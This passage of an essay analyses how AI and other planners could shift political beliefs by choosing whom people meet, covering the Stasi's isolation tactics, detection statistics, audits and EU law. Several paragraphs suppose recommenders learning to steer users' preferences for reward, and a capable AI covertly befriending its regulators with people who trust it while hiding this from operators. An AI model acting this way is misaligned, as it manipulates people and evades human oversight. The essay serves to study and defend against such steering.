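The total could be smaller if chatbots and roommates mainly persuade the same people. Either might win over somebody with no firm view on basic income, and whichever came second would then change little. A roommate could also reverse the chatbot's effect by pointing out that some of its claims were wrong.

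But conversation and placement together could shift beliefs by more than the sum of their separate effects. Conversations have large effects that fade, while the group week at Sciences Po mainly stopped like-minded students from drifting apart. An AI could first argue a person into a new position and then introduce them to people who already hold it. If this company doubled the share of the conversation's effect that survives, from 14% to 28%, the person would keep 0.10 SD from the conversation. Adding the 0.05 SD from the placement would bring the total to 0.15 SD, compared with 0.10 SD without the doubling. The doubling is only an assumption, but it has some support from the women of Bennington, who kept their new views better among liberals than back home.

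## Who could abuse this influence, and would anyone notice?

Steering beliefs through introductions requires matches that people accept, some knowledge of what those people think, a forecast of who will influence whom, and months or years of waiting. Companies and governments already have some of these. An AI might also start steering people without anyone asking it to.

### A company, a government and an AI

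A company that runs a social network already chooses which contacts to suggest to members and holds much of the data needed to predict the effects. Suppose it wants members to oppose a tax on online advertising. Its engineers could train a model to predict how each new contact would change what a member posts about the tax, use the predictions to rank suggestions, and test the new ranking on a few million members. The company wouldn't have to publish an argument against the tax. But every engineer who knew about the change would have to keep quiet, and members could still ignore the suggestions.

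A government can make people accept its matches. It assigns conscripts to barracks and pupils to schools, and it may be able to order a company to change its software. Its main difficulty is that the army, the schools and the housing offices would each have to follow the plan and keep it secret.

An AI could start steering people simply because doing so raises its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a content recommender whose makers judge it by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that training a recommender for long-term results gives it a direct incentive to shift people's preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

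Both papers are about content, but the reasoning also applies to introductions. Suppose a system suggests 100 contacts a year to each member, and that moderates accept 20% of suggestions while committed partisans accept 30%. If the AI is scored only on the next acceptance, it has no reason to change anyone's views. If it is scored on the year's total, it might use the first 20 suggestions to introduce a moderate to partisans. The moderate accepts only three of them but becomes a partisan and then accepts 24 of the remaining 80, which raises the total from 20 to 27.

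Three new contacts would rarely change someone that much, so the real gain would be far smaller. But an AI with millions of members could detect a small gain and learn to pursue it, without any political aim or concept of politics. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* calls an incentive "hidden" while the program behaves as if it didn't exist, and warns that changing the training method can make the program act on it. A system that had never steered anyone could therefore start after an update.

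A more capable AI might do this deliberately, for example by introducing the officials who regulate it to people who trust it. It would need access to a matching system and would have to hide its plan from its operators while the friendships formed.

### Four things a planner might want

Moving a whole population's average opinion is the least promising use of this influence, because a great many people would have to accept their matches, and equal shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

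A few officials are a better target, because a planner can reserve the best companions for them. Suppose the planner wants a bill to pass, and ten undecided members of a legislature are each equally likely to vote either way. In the middle case for one target, four years of well-chosen companions raise a member's chance of supporting the bill from 50% to 57%. The chance that at least six of the ten support it then rises from 38% to 56%. The effect is probably smaller for real legislators, who are older than the students in most of the studies and choose much of their own company.

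Bringing extremists together requires even less influence, since they already want to meet. If one person in 10,000 favors political violence and acquaintances form at random, an extremist with 500 acquaintances knows an average of 0.05 others, so most know none. A people recommender could introduce twenty of them to each other in an afternoon. The main danger is what they might do together. Their views may also harden, as happened with like-minded pairs in Germany after one conversation.

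Without persuading anyone, a planner can also keep critics of a government or company from finding each other. The system leaves them off each other's lists of suggestions or houses them at opposite ends of a campus.

### How the Stasi isolated dissidents

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, tried to isolate critics without an algorithm. In its first decades it mostly arrested them. By the 1970s the government wanted international recognition, and Western embassies and press offices had opened in East Berlin, so it looked for less visible methods. *Zersetzung* (2024), by LAkD, the Brandenburg state office that deals with the legacy of the dictatorship, describes the methods that followed.

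In 1976 the Stasi issued Directive 1/76, which set rules for *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition". According to the text published by Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's website, the aim was to splinter, paralyze, disorganize and isolate opponents. Officers looked into a person's family, friends and colleagues, wrote a detailed plan and had a superior approve it. Mielke's *Stasi Guidelines on the Development and Management of "Operational Cases"* (1976), a translation of the directive's opening, instructed them to use informers to map the circles and contacts through which an "enemy" might gain influence.

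Some of the Stasi's measures directly controlled who met whom. The directive suggested disrupting a group by giving its members workplaces far apart. The Stasi also had other agencies call members up for military service or expel them from the country. When a peace group in the Pankow district of Berlin held public events, the Stasi sent many of its own staff, mainly to put off people who wanted an open discussion rather than to win the argument.

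Other measures turned friends against each other. In November 1976 the Stasi arrested several members of a circle in Jena but deliberately left one of them, Siegfried Reiprich, free. It spread hints that he was an informer, and interrogators told the others that he had testified against them. The suspicion followed him to the West and did not disappear completely until the Stasi's files were opened.

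These methods took a lot of labor. In 1989 the Stasi had about 189,000 informers, or one for every 89 East Germans. In 2007 an official in Saxony estimated that *Zersetzung* had done lasting harm to about 5,000 people. An AI could get much of the same information about people's relationships from contact lists and messages, and could separate people without an informer in every group. But the Stasi relied heavily on forged letters, faked photographs and rumors, and a system that only makes or prevents introductions couldn't use those. The precedent is therefore stronger evidence that a government might want to separate its critics than that separation alone would silence them.

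### Why each match looks innocent

LAkD notes that the Stasi's victims could fairly easily recognize a setback at work as repression, but found it much harder to see that somebody was trying to break up their marriage. One Stasi plan failed because its victim could see the pattern. Strangers kept coming to the dissident Wolfgang Templin's home to buy or sell something. Each had received a card, supposedly from Templin, answering their classified ad. Templin collected the cards, and the more he had, the more easily he could convince the angry visitors that something was wrong. The Stasi stopped after he went public and the West German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported the story.

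Each user of a matching system sees only their own matches. A student with a persuasive conservative roommate has no reason to suspect anything, since many students get one by chance. Even if students compared their matches, they couldn't list the people the system had kept away from them.

An outsider could look for a change in beliefs by comparing steered people with similar people whom nobody had steered. As with an experiment on matching software, each group needs about 16 / d² people. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where the 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the 2 is there because chance affects both groups' averages. For the effect of one placement at Sciences Po, this gives

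16 / 0.05² = 6,400 people in each group

A university with 2,000 new students a year would need more than six years to reach that number, even if it put half of them in the comparison group. Detecting an effect of 0.02 SD would take 40,000 people in each group. If the planner has targeted only 200 officials, comparing them with 200 others would reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 SD or more, which is larger than the middle case for one target.

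Checking the matches themselves requires data on far fewer people. Suppose fair matching would give half of all undecided students a conservative roommate, and a biased program gives 60% of them one. Checking about 200 assignments would then give an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

An auditor has to know what fair matching would have produced, which isn't obvious because even matching people on sleep schedules can produce a political pattern by accident. The auditor also has to know which trait to check, because testing 1,000 traits with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each would produce about 50 false alarms even if the matching were fair.

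### What could be done about it

An operator could match a small share of its users at random and compare them with everyone else after a year. Carroll and colleagues propose a similar comparison for content recommenders. Before release, designers would predict how the recommender will shift users' preferences and compare that with a "safe" shift, such as the one that would happen without interference.

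Comparing other users with a large enough group matched at random can help reveal attempts to move average opinion. The comparison can still understate the effect, because people in the group have friends whom the system has steered. It wouldn't reveal a plan aimed at twenty officials, because changing their opinions would hardly move the average. People matched at random may also get worse roommates or dates than other users, so a company has a reason to keep the group small.

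Outside auditors could look at who is shown to whom, but they would miss any attempt to keep critics apart unless their records included the candidates the system considered and left out. They would also need to know or guess users' politics, which many people would rather not have on file. One compromise is for auditors to run their tests inside the company's systems and take away only the totals.

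Operators could also publish what their matching systems aim for. This would make it riskier to add a political forecast to the score, since the operator would have to disclose it or lie. Disclosure would do less to stop an AI that has learned to steer people by itself. A company might truthfully announce that its system maximizes accepted invitations over a year, the aim that caused the steering in the earlier example. Real systems are also hard to sum up in one aim. Dantas Franco and colleagues note that these systems combine users' activity, interests and networks in complex ways, so operators would need to publish audit results along with the aims.

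People can limit most attempts to change their minds by refusing matches, especially if they can also switch to another service. But refusal is no safeguard when the system introduces extremists who want to meet, or when it keeps critics apart without asking them. A directory that people can search without the system's help would protect critics better, although they would still need to know whom to look for.

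### What European law covers

The European Union's Digital Services Act covers recommender systems in general, not only those that recommend posts or videos. Article 27 requires online platforms to give users basic information about how their recommenders work (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms (those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess and reduce "systemic risks". According to legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, these risks include harm to civic discourse and elections, and platforms must consider their recommenders "and any other relevant algorithmic system". A list of suggested contacts should fall under this wording.

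The act's approach also suits the problem, because an introduction is rarely objectionable by itself and a law that covered only single items would miss the pattern across introductions. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* explains that the duty applies to how a service works as a whole, while moderators handle single illegal posts. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) published its second report on the most prominent and recurrent risks in July 2026, and these reports give regulators a regular place to raise the subject.

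However, the act's strictest duties don't apply to smaller dating apps. A university housing office or an army isn't an online platform, so the act doesn't cover most of the institutions that can compel people to accept a match.

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques, whoever uses them, but only if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm", as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. It would be hard to show that a roommate caused significant harm by moving someone's politics 0.05 standard deviations to the left. A campaign to isolate dissidents would be a stronger case, given what *Zersetzung* did to its victims, but the act exempts systems used only for national security.

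It's also debatable whether secret matching is manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert, hiding the influencer's intentions or exploiting weaknesses to avoid scrutiny. A planner who picks roommates for their politics hides an intention, but the roommate's arguments are sincere, and the student can weigh them like any others. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from nudging, which changes the choices in front of a person, and secret matching resembles a nudge in some ways.

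### Why safety tests look at messages

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view on a question about public policy, finance or health, then either chatted with the model for at least five turns or read information cards. Afterward they rated their view again and faced choices involving real money. The study expands on tests Google published with the model and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

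Other safety research also focuses on conversations with AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines the risk of persuasion and manipulation as significant shifts of opinion "through dialogue", and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) classifies emotional manipulation in conversations between people and AI. The earlier tests that Akbulut and colleagues review mostly use fixed prompts, simulated users or people chatting with a model. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by international experts, found limited evidence that malicious actors use AI to manipulate people or that people widely share manipulative AI content.

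These examples support the claim that AI safety research neglects control over social contact, but they don't cover every laboratory. Other fields do study it. Network scientists have spent years simulating systems that recommend people to each other, and *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024) covers manipulation by reinforcement learning, in a model where the recommender affects how strongly people influence each other. There seems to be no safety test that uses such a system on real people and measures their beliefs.

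Researchers with limited time should probably study how AI conversations change beliefs before they study how matching does. A conversation with an AI initially shifts views much further than choosing whom someone meets, and many matching systems can only make suggestions. A laboratory can also finish a chat experiment before it releases a model, whereas friendships take months to form.

This argument is strongest for average opinion and weaker for officials, extremists and isolated critics, because in those cases a planner can do damage without moving the average. Akbulut and colleagues also point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

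A first test need not take months, either. A laboratory could ask a model to assign roommates, include the students' politics in the data, and mention that the housing director supports one party. About 200 assignments of undecided students could show whether the model favored that party as strongly as the biased program in the earlier example. The test would measure only whether the assignments were slanted, not whether they influenced the students. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, how often a model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how many people it influenced.
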